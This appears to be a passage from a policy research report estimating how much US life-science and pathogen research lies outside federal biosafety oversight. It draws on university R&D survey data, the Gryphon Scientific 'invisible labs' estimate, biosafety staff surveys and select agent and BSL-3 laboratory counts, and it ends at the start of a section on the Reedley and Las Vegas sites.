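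### Foundations, gifts and endowments

Tax records give a much larger figure for philanthropy than the survey does. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) traces grants to research institutions using Form 990, the public return that American charities file and the Internal Revenue Service now releases in machine-readable form. The paper finds about $30 billion a year in grants and compares this with the level of NIH funding. In fiscal 2024, universities reported spending $6.7 billion from nonprofit organisations on research in all fields.

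Both figures can be right. The $30 billion is what funders gave to institutions that do research, which may not be universities, and these grants can pay for buildings, scholarships or endowments. HERD counts only what universities spent on research in a single year. The $30 billion is therefore not a measure of privately funded research, let alone of research outside federal oversight.

Shekhtman and colleagues also found that funders strongly prefer local organisations and that their relationships with recipients become more entrenched over time, whereas federal grants tend to have fixed terms. If that pattern holds for individual laboratories, a laboratory that loses its federal grant may well keep its foundation money.

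The budgets of well-known funders are no better for estimating this spending. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the largest private supporters of American biology, directly employs many of its scientists who work in laboratories on university campuses. HERD counts spending from a university's own operating funds, so it may miss some of the institute's spending. The Gates Foundation's total giving would overstate what it spends in US laboratories, because much of its health money goes abroad or towards delivering vaccines and medicines.

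Gifts are hard to trace because the same donor's money can end up in several categories. If a donor supports a virology laboratory through a grant from their private foundation, the university reports it as nonprofit funding. If the donor gives the money personally and restricts it to research, the university reports it under "other". If the donor gives it without restrictions and a dean later spends it on the same laboratory, it counts as the university's own funds.

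The definitions published with the 2024 data count money that passes through a university's fundraising foundation as the university's own funds. In the fiscal 2025 form for its *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, NCSES instructs universities to report this money by its original source, with restricted gifts under "other". Some movement between the two categories in the 2025 data may therefore reflect how the money was classified rather than a change in funding.

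Endowment income is even harder to trace. A university invests many gifts together and spends part of the return each year. That money may pass through a general budget, alongside tuition, patient fees and state appropriations, before it pays for a new professor's equipment. An auditor inside the university could perhaps reconstruct the path, but the survey data are not enough to do so.

These categories still allow a rough range for philanthropy's share of university life-science funding. Counting only nonprofit organisations gives $4.1 billion, or 6% of the total. Adding everything under "other", plus an estimated $11.4 billion of research that universities fund themselves, gives $17.7 billion, or 26%. The upper figure is certainly too high, because it counts all tuition and patient income spent on research as donations.

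### Foreign sponsors

Universities spent $1.75 billion from foreign sources on research across all fields in fiscal 2024, or 1.5% of their research spending, according to NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures from foreign sources*. Foreign companies supplied $835 million, foreign nonprofits $423 million and foreign governments $375 million, and foreign universities supplied most of the rest. In 2010, the total was $653 million, or 1.1% of research spending.

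NCSES does not give the foreign total for life science. If life science's share of foreign money were the same as its share of all university research spending, that total would be about $1 billion. This money is already in the business, nonprofit and "other" rows of the table above, so adding it as a seventh source would count it twice.

The Department of Education collects separate figures under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which has long required universities to disclose foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year from a single source. These figures disagree with HERD's partly because Section 117 covers money for any purpose, so a foreign government's contract to train students appears there but not in HERD. Section 117 also counts gifts and contracts when universities receive or sign them, whereas HERD counts money when they spend it, which might be years later.

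Some foreign research money appears only in HERD, because a $100,000 grant from a foreign foundation, for example, can fall below the disclosure threshold. The two datasets also define "foreign" differently. If the US subsidiary of a Swiss drug company sponsors a study, it counts as domestic in HERD but can count as a foreign source under the disclosure law if it is acting for its parent. HERD is the better starting point for measuring foreign-funded biology because it at least isolates research, and the disclosures can then be used to look for particular sponsors.

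### How much each kind of rule reaches

Applying the two kinds of reach to the $66.8 billion gives very different results.

| Rule tested | Life-science spending not reached | Share of university life science |
|---|---|---|
| Project-level reach, using sources as reported | $30.2 billion | 45% |
| Project-level reach, counting all cost sharing and unrecovered overhead as federal projects | $25.5 billion | 38% |
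| Institution-wide reach | Probably under $0.7 billion | Probably under 1% |

The last row is a judgement, because NCSES does not publish a list of universities without federal life-science money. For scale, the 244 small institutions that filled in the short form spent $164 million on research in all fields, of which $78 million was federal. Even if the other $86 million all went to life science on campuses with no federal grants, it would be about 0.1% of university life-science spending.

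Some larger institutions may also have no federal life-science money. If they accounted for 2% of the nonfederal total, they would add $0.6 billion. A higher share seems unlikely because university research is so concentrated. The top 30 institutions do 42% of it, and 28 of them have medical schools.

Changing from a project-level to an institution-wide rule extends coverage to about $30 billion a year of nonfederal money in university laboratories, without changing who pays. Under the July 2026 policy, research funded with this money is subject to the duty to evaluate but not to the funding ban.

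The two measures can differ widely, as they do at Texas A&M University. Federal sources paid for only 39% of its $1.433 billion in research in fiscal 2025, according to the university's *Texas A&M Reports Record $1.433 Billion in FY25 Research Expenditures* (2026). The university paid for 29%, and state and local governments for 23%. Project-level reach would leave 61% of its research uncovered. Institution-wide reach would cover all of its life science if at least one of its federal grants is for life science, which is close to certain at a university with large agricultural and veterinary programmes.

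The NIH Guidelines cover somewhat less research than the July 2026 policy because only NIH money triggers them, but the difference is probably small at large universities. HHS, NIH's parent department, provided $30.9 billion of the $36.6 billion in federal funding for university life science in 2024.

### Federal cuts and the nonfederal share

The nonfederal share can rise even if nobody starts a new privately funded project. If N is nonfederal spending and F is federal spending, then:

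nonfederal share = N ÷ (N + F)

When F falls and N stays the same, the share goes up. The following table applies this to university life science in 2024.

| Fall in federal spending | Federal ($ billion) | Nonfederal ($ billion) | Nonfederal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 30.2 | 45% |
| 10% | 32.9 | 30.2 | 48% |
| 20% | 29.3 | 30.2 | 51% |
| 30% | 25.6 | 30.2 | 54% |

A fall of about 17% in federal spending would make most university life science nonfederal. If federal spending falls by 20%, the nonfederal share becomes 51%. If universities replace half of the lost money from their own funds, the share becomes 54%, even though that money may be paying the same people to continue the same experiments. When NIH terminates a grant and the university keeps the laboratory open, the project moves beyond the reach of project-level federal oversight.

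Nationally, federal commitments to life-science research have fallen modestly so far, from $43.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $38.6 billion in 2024 and a preliminary $37.4 billion in 2025, according to NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development*. The larger drop came in fiscal 2024, which ended in September, before the Trump administration took office. Companies seem to have borne most of it, because federal research commitments across all fields fell by $4.1 billion for businesses that year, compared with $1.3 billion for universities. The end of pandemic contracts may be the reason.

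In fiscal 2025, federal R&D commitments to universities fell by 3.9%. If federally funded university spending on life science fell by the same proportion and other funding stayed constant, the nonfederal share would rise only from 45% to 46%. But spending may not fall at the same time as commitments, because universities spend a grant over several years. A drop in new awards reduces spending gradually, while terminating a grant can stop spending from it at once.

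NIH awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office, according to an analysis described in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026). Grant dollars may not have fallen by 12%, because an agency can make fewer but larger awards. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation was more than $1 billion behind on its grants shortly before the fiscal year ended. The administration had also cancelled many existing grants.

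The nonfederal share of a university's research funding can rise even when nonfederal sponsors pay less, as happened at Harvard in fiscal 2026. Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20% that year, to $506 million, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Revenue from nonfederal sponsors also fell, from $345 million to $333 million, but because federal revenue fell faster, the nonfederal share of sponsored research rose from 35% to 40%.

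The pattern differed at other universities. The University of Florida (2026) estimated that its total research spending rose by $6.5 million in fiscal 2026 while spending on federally funded projects fell to $586 million, so its nonfederal spending must have grown. At Penn State (2026), total research spending rose by $32 million, but spending at its Applied Research Laboratory, which relies largely on the Defense Department, rose by $48 million. Spending on the rest of the university's research must therefore have fallen by about $16 million. A university-wide total can hide a loss in biology when defence work is growing.

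The fiscal 2025 HERD data, released in late November 2026, cover only the start of the cuts, since the fiscal year at most universities ended in June 2025. Federal funding was still rising at some universities. At the University of Texas at Austin, federally funded research rose from nearly $700 million to nearly $850 million, including $393 million from the Defense Department, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). The fiscal 2026 HERD data will be the first to show the effect of the cuts over a full year.

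Under an institution-wide rule, cuts of this kind barely change the uncovered share, because a university that loses half of its federal life-science grants must still evaluate all its life-science research. But if a university with $300 million a year of nonfederal life-science research lost its last federal life-science grant, the whole $300 million would move outside the rule at once, even if every laboratory carried on as before. The funding penalties in the July 2026 policy could themselves have this effect. Harvard, with $506 million in federal research revenue after its cuts, is still far from losing its last such grant.

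## The Gryphon Scientific estimate of private pathogen research

Spending surveys are little help in estimating how much pathogen research companies do, because they do not separate it from the rest of biology. One study, Gryphon Scientific's *Characterizing Private-Sector Research on Human Pathogens in the United States* (2023), has tried to estimate this for the whole country. It put the private share of human pathogen research at about a quarter, and found that about a quarter of the private organisations doing this research fall outside the main federal rules. The two figures cannot be multiplied to get the share of US pathogen research with no federal oversight, because the first is a share of research activities and the second is a share of organisations. The real share could be well below or well above the 6% that multiplying them gives.

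### What the study found

Gryphon was a biosafety and public health consultancy in Maryland. It carried out the government's risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function research, which informed the 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, paid for the 2023 study.

*Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research* (Greene, Cerles and Casagrande, 2024) is the journal version, a six-page article published the following year in *Health Security*. All three authors worked for Deloitte by then, but they had finished the research and the manuscript at Gryphon. The article is a second publication of the same work, so its later date does not make the estimate more recent.

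The results are best known from an opinion piece in TIME. Greene (2023), in *The Danger of ‘Invisible’ Biolabs Across the U.S.*, written with Jassi Pannu and Allison Berke, reported that private organisations perform about a quarter of US human pathogen research activities, and that about a quarter of those organisations are "invisible". An invisible laboratory meets three conditions:

- It is privately operated, meaning that it is neither academic nor part of government.
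- It receives no government funding.
- It does not work with select agents.

These conditions follow from how federal rules apply to laboratories, which must obey award terms only if they receive federal money and must register only if they have select agents.

A laboratory can be "invisible" in this sense without being secret or unsafe. A start-up with a website, a published address and a careful safety officer is invisible if it funds its own work and studies ordinary flu strains. Import permits, worker safety law and local codes still apply, and Greene says many private laboratories have voluntarily adopted excellent safety practices.

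The TIME piece gives only rounded versions of the two fractions, with no counts or margin of error. Its most important omission is a definition of "research activity", which could mean a project, a published experiment or a laboratory's whole programme on one pathogen. A company that has spent ten years on a single influenza vaccine might count once if the unit is a programme, but dozens of times if it is a published experiment. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a quarter of activities is more or less than a quarter of the money or the staff.

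The one-quarter figure is also based on who performs the activities, not who funds them, so it cannot be used as the share of pathogen projects that a project-level rule misses.

### Which rules the invisible category tests

The invisible category comes closest to the narrowest measure of the uncovered share, in which both institution-wide rules and select agent law count as oversight. The match is only approximate because the category classifies whole organisations, and a visible organisation can still have mostly invisible research.

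Suppose a company works on one select agent and ten unlisted viruses, all with its own money. The company is visible to the federal government through the select agent programme. But the programme's rules apply only to the listed agent, so the work on the other ten viruses gets no more federal attention than it would at an invisible laboratory.

Federal funding can have the same effect. A company whose only federal award is a Defense Department contract for protective masks would be visible, but it would not have to follow the NIH Guidelines. It would also not have to evaluate its research under the July 2026 policy unless the contract counted as life-science funding.

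A quarter is therefore probably a low estimate of the share of private organisations that do at least some pathogen research outside these rules. The other three quarters have some link to federal oversight, but that oversight may not cover all their research.

### Why the two quarters do not make 6%

Multiplying the two published fractions, a quarter and a quarter, gives 6.25%. That is the invisible laboratories' share of all human pathogen research activities only if invisible organisations do as much research, on average, as other private organisations. The fractions don't show whether they do.

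An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the country has 1,600 human pathogen research activities. A quarter of them, 400, take place at 100 private organisations, 25 of which are invisible. Both of Gryphon's fractions hold in every row below.

| Activities per invisible organisation | Activities per other private organisation | Activities at invisible organisations | Share of all 1,600 |
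|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 6.25% |
| 7 | 3 | 175 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 250 | 15.6% |

The general formula is:

invisible share of activities = p × (q × r) ÷ (q × r + 1 − q)

Here p is the private share of activities, q is the invisible share of private organisations, and r is the average number of activities at an invisible organisation divided by the average at other private organisations. If p and q are both 25%, invisible organisations account for 6.25% of all activities only when r is 1. Their share approaches zero as r approaches zero, and it cannot exceed 25% because that is the share of all private organisations combined.

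Rounding adds more uncertainty. If "about a quarter" can mean anything from 20% to 30%, the product ranges from 4% to 9% even when all the organisations are the same size. If r also varies from one fifth to five, the range widens to roughly 1% to 20%.

The low end of that range seems more likely than the high end, because a single government award or select agent makes an organisation visible, and a large organisation has more chances to acquire one. If each activity had an independent one-in-five chance of involving either, an organisation with one activity would have an 80% chance of being invisible, compared with about 11% for an organisation with ten.

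Real companies' choices are less random than this arithmetic assumes. A firm that dislikes federal paperwork will probably avoid it on every project, so size must matter less than the arithmetic implies. A few big drug makers that fund all their own infectious disease research could also do more of it than dozens of start-ups. But invisible organisations are probably smaller than average, so 6% is more likely to be too high than too low, provided the study found invisible organisations as easily as the others.

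Canadian data show that a count of organisations can differ greatly from a count of what happens inside them. Canada oversees pathogen laboratories regardless of who funds them, so it has records for private ones. According to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, private facilities held 533 active licences in 2023 (51% of the total) and academic facilities held 216 (21%). Academic laboratories reported 32 of that year's 63 confirmed exposure incidents, and private laboratories reported four.

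Neither figure measures the amount of research. Private facilities may do safer work or report fewer of their accidents, and a university may need only a few licences to cover many laboratories. An estimate of the private share of Canada's pathogen sector could therefore be half if based only on licences, or 6% if based only on incidents. Gryphon's figure of a quarter of organisations has the same limitation as the licence data.

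### What could move the estimate

Unpublished company research is probably the largest source of error. University scientists need papers and grants, and both leave public records. A company may publish nothing until it has a patent or a product, and may never publish its failed projects. A count that depends on public records will therefore miss more private research than academic research.

Suppose a count finds 25 private activities and 75 others, but half of all private activities leave no trace. The true numbers are then 50 and 75, so the private share is 40%.

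Invisible organisations are the hardest to find, because they appear in neither federal award records nor the select agent programme's files. Federal officials do not seem to have known about the private laboratory in Reedley, California, that prompted the TIME piece until a city code officer came across it. In the example of 100 private organisations with four activities each, suppose the 25 invisible ones are only half of those that exist. Adding the missing 25 raises the invisible share of private organisations from 25% to 40%, and the invisible share of all activities from 6.25% to 11.8%. This undercount could offset or outweigh the effect of their smaller size.

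Nonprofit research institutes are private in the sense that they are neither academic nor government, but Greene notes that the NIH Guidelines cover virtually all nonprofit biology research organisations, so few of them can be invisible. If 40 of the 100 private organisations were nonprofits and none of those were invisible, all 25 invisible organisations would be among the 60 companies. The invisible share of companies would then be 42%, not 25%. Anyone who applies the Gryphon figure to the biotechnology industry needs to know how many nonprofits are in the denominator.

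Research at a contract laboratory can be attributed to the laboratory that performs it or to the client that decides what the work will be. Suppose a drug company with no federal money hires an outside laboratory to test an antiviral, and the laboratory also has an NIH contract. The experiment belongs to a visible organisation if counted by performer and to an invisible one if counted by client. Federal agencies are significant customers of the industry to which contract laboratories belong, so many of these laboratories may be visible because of one contract.

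The study covers only human pathogens, so it excludes research on pathogens that infect only livestock or crops, whose release could still do great economic damage. The private share of that research may well be higher, since agricultural science at universities relies more on nonfederal money than biomedical science does. University funding is weak evidence about companies, but the difference is a reason not to apply Gryphon's estimate of one quarter to pathogens in general.

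The estimate is also getting old. Gryphon published it in July 2023, using data from that year or earlier. Many companies took federal money during the pandemic to develop tests, vaccines and treatments, and one such contract was enough to make a company visible. When the contracts ended, some of these companies may have become invisible without changing their research. Cuts to university grants since then would also raise the private share of activities if they have led universities to do less pathogen research. Both changes would make the current figures higher than Gryphon's, but there are no data on how much higher.

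No later study seems to have repeated the count, and no independent group seems to have checked it. Either would be worth doing, because a figure quoted this widely should not depend on one team and because the researchers have a position on the policy question. Casagrande's *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2023) called for a single biosafety system covering all dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research. He testified as chair of Gryphon's board, three months before the report came out. Greene and his TIME co-authors want a federal agency with similar powers. These positions are not evidence of a mistake, and people who study a gap in oversight often end up wanting to close it.

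### Whether the riskiest private work exists

Most research on human pathogens does not involve making them more dangerous. For example, a company that tests a new antibiotic on hospital bacteria is doing human pathogen research, and hardly anyone thinks a national panel should review it first. The Gryphon fractions therefore don't show whether any US company does the riskiest kind of research, which is making a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

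Gerald Epstein, who worked on the 2017 policy guidance at the White House science office, was unsure whether such pathogen research happens in the private sector, according to Undark's 2024 interview *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*. He was still unsure in April 2025, at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Building Resilience* (2025). He said of the view that there is little privately funded work: "I'm not sure about that. That might be right."

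Epstein wants a law anyway, because the police cannot investigate something that is not a crime. If a man in a bar boasts of enhancing a virus in his garage, they may have nothing to look into. This argument does not require an estimate of how much private research there is, because it would apply even if there were none today.

Biosafety Now, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of this research, is more confident that companies avoid it. Its co-founder Bryce Nickels and the health economist Jay Bhattacharya wrote *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act* (2024) in support of a Senate bill to create an independent review board for federally funded work. They argue that enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen has no civilian use and no medical or commercial value, and that an accident would expose a company to unlimited liability. They conclude that probably no private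 company has done it or would do it.

They mention a possible counterexample, a 2023 hidden-camera video in which a drug company employee apparently described a programme to make viruses more dangerous. The report was later denied. They also suggest that lawmakers consider covering private laboratories, in the same bill or a separate one. This narrows their disagreement with Epstein, since both sides would accept a law that covers private research, but Nickels and Bhattacharya see federal funding as the vital issue and private research as a minor one still to be settled.

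Their argument from liability is reasonable for a large drug maker, which has much to lose and lawyers to warn it of the risk. It is weaker for a start-up, whose owners can generally lose no more than they have invested. It also assumes that a court could trace an outbreak to its source, and the continuing dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how hard that can be. Epstein also takes liability seriously and has suggested that insurers could press laboratories to be careful, but he points out that a laboratory might escape liability by showing it had followed accepted standards of care.

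A bigger problem with the argument from profit is that companies have commercial reasons to study how viruses change. At the Brookings Institution event, the virologist Jesse Bloom gave the example of an early Regeneron antibody against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious illness in infants. The antibody failed in clinical trials because viruses with resistance mutations were already circulating. SARS-CoV-2 likewise evolved to escape most of the early antibody treatments. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in an antibody would want to know which mutations defeat it before they appear in circulating viruses.

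A company can test whether a virus will become resistant to a drug by growing it in the presence of the drug and seeing what survives. Making an agent resist treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy, so some ordinary drug development could at least require evaluation if the company took federal life-science money. This work is very different from deliberately building a pandemic virus. Companies can often use harmless surrogates or computer models, and Bloom considers it an open question how much of the work needs the dangerous virus itself. But "no commercial value" is too strong a claim for the whole category, even if it is right for the most alarming experiments.

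### The horsepox synthesis

The best-known case of industry-funded work of this general kind is the synthesis of horsepox, a close relative of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) recounts that Canadian academics with pharmaceutical industry funding announced in 2018 that they had made horsepox, which no longer exists in nature. The product was a vaccine candidate meant to give people immunity without spreading between them or making them ill. Critics worried that the work had made it easier for others to synthesise smallpox.

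Epstein, then at the National Defense University, concluded that both the money and the ability to create and manipulate potential pandemic pathogens exist outside government. That is a fair reading, and the case also suggests that companies can have a reason to pay for such work, since this one had a product in mind and was willing to fund the reconstruction of an extinct virus to get it.

The case is much weaker evidence about uncovered research in the United States. The work took place in Canada, which Casagrande lists among the countries with comprehensive oversight of pathogen laboratories. The scientists announced it themselves, so it was not hidden. They were also academics, so a count like Gryphon's would not have included the project in the private quarter.

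If the same project were proposed in the United States today, the July 2026 policy would require an evaluation at a university with federal life-science funding, because bringing back an extinct agent is another of the policy's seven outcomes, but would only encourage one at a company with no federal funding. Horsepox is also a single case, and no number of foreign cases would give a rate for American companies.

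### What biosafety staff report

The nearest thing to a rate comes from a survey of people who work in biosafety. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, invited 1,096 biosafety contacts to take part in March and April 2024 and analysed answers from 520 who worked in the United States. One question asked whether the respondent's workplace conducts research that may generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are the answers by sector, leaving out people who did not know or did not reply:

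| Type of workplace | May generate enhanced pandemic pathogens |
|---|---|
| Public | 21% |
| Private nonprofit | 18% |
| Private for-profit | 18% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Taken at face value, they mean that companies are about as likely as universities to do the riskiest research, which would seriously weaken the argument that liability and lack of profit deter them. The gap was wider for dual-use research of concern, with 9 of 49 for-profit respondents answering yes, compared with 89 of 209 at public institutions.

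The 18% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only 8 of 45 people, who were not randomly sampled. Even in a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true share of about 9% to 31%. Several respondents may also work for the same employer, so the eight people may represent fewer than eight companies.

The respondents may also have read the question as covering more work than the policy does. In the Undark interview, Epstein said that only four projects had gone through the federal review for enhanced pathogens in seven years, although 10% to 20% of biosafety officers in a survey said their institutions did such work. He did not know whether the officers had misunderstood what the policy covered or a lot of research was going ahead without a review it should have had.

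The small number of federal reviews casts doubt on the survey results. A fifth of respondents at public institutions said yes, but federal reviewers have seen only four projects, and overstatement probably explains part of the difference. The reviews applied only to proposals for HHS funding, so they are not direct evidence about companies. But if the for-profit respondents overstated to a similar degree, the true number among them could be one or two, or none, instead of eight.

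The survey's other weakness biases the results in the opposite direction. Gillum and colleagues found their respondents through a professional association for biosafety staff and NIH's list of contacts for institutional biosafety committees. An invisible laboratory is not required to have such a committee, and a small one may have no biosafety officer to join the association. Some of the for-profit workplaces in the sample probably also receive federal money. The survey is therefore better evidence about companies with an established safety programme than about those Greene was worried about.

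The for-profit workplaces that answered were less likely to go beyond the federal policy. Only 12 of 44 said they reviewed experiments for dual-use risks it did not cover, compared with 76 of 166 public institutions and 43 of 83 private nonprofits.

Calculating a percentage for the riskiest research would require both federal and private counts, but HHS does not widely publish how many projects it has on higher-risk pathogens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, raised the matter in a January 2026 report. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation, but said it would work towards public transparency about the scope of this research.

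## Counting laboratories and registrations

Another way to estimate the private share is to count registered organisations or laboratories of a given containment level. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps the only US pathogen register that applies regardless of who funds the work, and private organisations make up 22% of those registered. There is no equivalent list of biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories, which meet the second-highest of four containment standards and handle agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Many of these laboratories hold no select agents, so they do not appear in the register.

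### Select agent registrations

The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report counts 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. It sorts them by who runs them, not by who funds the work.

| Type of organisation | Registered | Share | With BSL-3 laboratories | Access approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 36% | 69 | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 65 | 972 |
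| Companies | 39 | 17% | 16 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 20 | 2,763 |
| Private nonprofits | 12 | 5% | 11 | 752 |
| Total | 230 | 100% | 181 | 9,225 |

The last column counts people with permission to handle select agents, and counts someone twice if they have access at two organisations.

Companies and private nonprofits make up 22% of the organisations and hold 21% of the access approvals, but they are only 15% of the organisations with BSL-3 laboratories. Of the 39 companies, 16 have a BSL-3 laboratory, compared with 69 of the 82 academic institutions. Many of the other companies probably work with toxins, such as botulinum neurotoxin, which drug makers sell as a medicine.

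Much of the registered work is not research. Most of the state and local registrants are probably public health laboratories, which need select agents to test samples for them. Leaving out all 66 state and local registrants raises the private share from 22% to 31%. The higher figure may be closer to the private share of organisations doing select agent research, although some companies and universities also hold agents for diagnosis or production.

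The register has shrunk by about a fifth since 2015, when the Federal Select Agent Program counted 291 organisations, 18% of them companies and 6% private nonprofits. Those percentages imply about 70 private organisations, compared with 51 in 2024. The private share of registrants therefore fell slightly while the private share of research spending rose. But the register can't show whether private laboratories that left it gave up pathogen work or switched to unlisted agents. The government also revised the list of agents in January 2025, so the next count could change even if no laboratory changes its work.

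At least 51 private organisations work with dangerous pathogens, but the private share could be higher or lower than the register shows, because the register misses both private and public laboratories that work only with unlisted agents. The private share of the full total would be 35% if the register missed 100 private and 100 public laboratories, and 16% if it missed 20 private and 200 public ones.

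Select agent law covers every organisation on the register, so none of them is outside that law, and the 22% is not an uncovered share either. The laboratories Gryphon calls "invisible" are, by definition, not on the register. Some of the registered companies may also have federal biodefence contracts, which would subject them to other rules, but the annual report does not give the number.

The report does count requests for especially sensitive experiments, which need the programme's prior approval. Examples include giving a select agent resistance to a drug used against it and combining SARS-CoV-2 with virulence genes from the original SARS virus. In 2024 the programme received two requests for these restricted experiments, both to produce recombinant botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both. Private organisations therefore made at most two such requests that year. The count excludes experiments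 on unlisted viruses and would miss any restricted experiment done without requesting approval.

### The missing count of BSL-3 laboratories

In 2007, GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked all the country's high-containment (BSL-3 and BSL-4) laboratories. None was responsible for doing so, and none knew how many there were. GAO also reported that much less was known about laboratories outside the select agent programme, or without federal funding, than about the rest. Even their locations and owners were often unknown.

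GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the national security adviser put one body in charge of assessing how many such laboratories the country had and needed. The adviser's staff refused, saying this would be a poor use of national security resources. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that there was still no reliable total. The United Kingdom, by contrast, requires new high-containment laboratories to notify its safety regulator before they start work with human, animal or genetically modified pathogens.

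GAO had no full count of laboratories, so it used those on the select agent register as a substitute. The 2009 report has the most detailed breakdown by sector. It covers BSL-3 laboratories whose owners had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the select agent programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

| Sector | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 130 | 395 |
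| State and local government | 118 | 295 |
| Academic | 120 | 474 |
| Private nonprofits | 28 | 125 |
| Companies | 19 | 73 |
| Total | 415 | 1,362 |

The private share rose from 11% to 15%, while companies made up only 5% in both years. Some of the growth in the total may be an artefact of registration, because the duty to register took full effect only in November 2003 and the biggest increase came in the first year. By 2010 the count, which now included BSL-4 laboratories, had reached 1,495. The White House science office disputed that high-containment laboratories had become more common. GAO admitted that its figures were incomplete but said they came from the most credible source available.

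The register is a weak substitute for a full count because organisations can build BSL-3 laboratories and never hold a select agent. CDC officials told GAO that many owners build to the BSL-3 standard because they anticipate future work, then operate at BSL-2 for some time. GAO also surveyed biosafety officers and others who knew about high-containment laboratories, and several said that theirs had no select agents and were not registered. The respondents were not a random sample, so their answers don't show how common such laboratories are.

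The word "laboratory" is also ambiguous, since on the register it can mean one room or a suite of rooms, whichever the owner prefers. GAO noted that CDC's two BSL-4 facilities contained a total of six laboratories. If a company had one large laboratory and a university had six small ones with the same total floor area, the company would be half of a count by organisation but a seventh of a count by laboratory. Floor area would be a better measure of capacity, but the figures are often unavailable.

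Private ownership is easier to establish for BSL-4, the highest containment level. Eight registered organisations had approval to work in BSL-4 laboratories in 2024. One was a private nonprofit and none was a company. CDC officials told GAO in 2009 that they believed they knew of every operating BSL-4 laboratory, reasoning that nobody would pay for one without planning to use a select agent that required it. GAO was less sure, citing a state laboratory in Virginia that could legally have opened without registering if it used only harmless substitutes and inactivated agents.

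### Finding BSL-3 laboratories through papers

Researchers can use scientific papers to find laboratories that no register lists. Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022) did this in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched the text of about two million English-language articles from 2006 to 2021 for phrases such as "BSL-3" and "biosafety level 3". They then looked for the institution whose laboratory had done the work and checked each result by reading the paper's methods.

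The study found 148 institutions in the United States, about a third of the roughly 430 it found worldwide. The American ones included federal research centres, universities and companies, a broader mix than in China, where most were state institutions. But the study doesn't give a number for each sector, so it can't be used to calculate the private share.

Even with those numbers, the method would probably undercount companies. It finds only laboratories that publish, and the articles came from PubMed Central, a free archive run by NIH. Federal grant policies require researchers to publish their findings and make them freely available, but a company that pays for its own experiments doesn't have to do either. Schuerger and colleagues think these policies are the main reason they found so many American institutions.

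The study put accuracy ahead of completeness, and the British result suggests how much it could miss. It found only five institutions in the United Kingdom, fewer than in Belgium. British scientists usually write "containment level 3", which the search terms would not match. That problem should be rare in American papers, but the search would still miss a US laboratory whose papers did not mention the containment level.

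The select agent register alone had 181 organisations with BSL-3 laboratories in 2024, more than the 148 American institutions that CSET found. Many of the 181 were state and local laboratories, which publish less. Matching CSET's institutions against the register would show how many had no select agents, but the programme's annual report gives totals without naming organisations.

A much larger count appeared in early 2026, when the website Global Research (2026) reported a worldwide total of 3,625 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, with 47% of the BSL-3 laboratories in the United States. It attributed these figures to a study in the *Journal of Public Health*. If nearly all of the 3,625 are BSL-3, the United States has about 1,700. This is surprisingly close to the 1,495 that GAO counted in 2010, since GAO left out every laboratory without select agents. The two counts may define a laboratory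 differently, or the newer one may miss many small sites. Calculating the private share from a national total would also require a record of who owns each laboratory.

### Biosafety committee registrations

Institutions that must follow the NIH Guidelines register their institutional biosafety committees with NIH. Some companies register committees voluntarily, so the number of companies with registered committees is not the number under federal oversight. GAO reported in 2009 that many companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but it gave no number.

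A company's voluntary registration is evidence that it has adopted a recognised safety procedure, but the company still counts as uncovered. Telling voluntary registrants apart from companies that must comply would require each company's funding records.

Clinical trials distort the numbers further. Testing a gene therapy, or a vaccine that uses an engineered virus, can count as recombinant research. Where the Guidelines apply to a trial, a biosafety committee must approve it for each site that treats participants. If a company tests one gene therapy at 40 private clinics, the register could gain 40 private entries, even if none of the clinics has a research laboratory. Many of those entries would be for committees that a contractor runs on the clinic's behalf.

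Private clinics that only host trials could easily inflate the private share of registrations. If a register listed 500 committees, 60 of them at company laboratories, the private share would be 12%. Adding 200 of these clinics would raise it to 37% without adding any laboratory experiments. A useful count of company registrations would have to exclude the trial sites, then identify which of the remaining companies registered voluntarily.

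The register can also miss laboratories that work only with unmodified pathogens, a gap that NIH's draft biosafety policy would narrow.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

Two unlicensed sites, in Reedley, California, and Las Vegas, Nevada, are a useful test of all these counts. Both appear to have been missing from every register because of how each register works.

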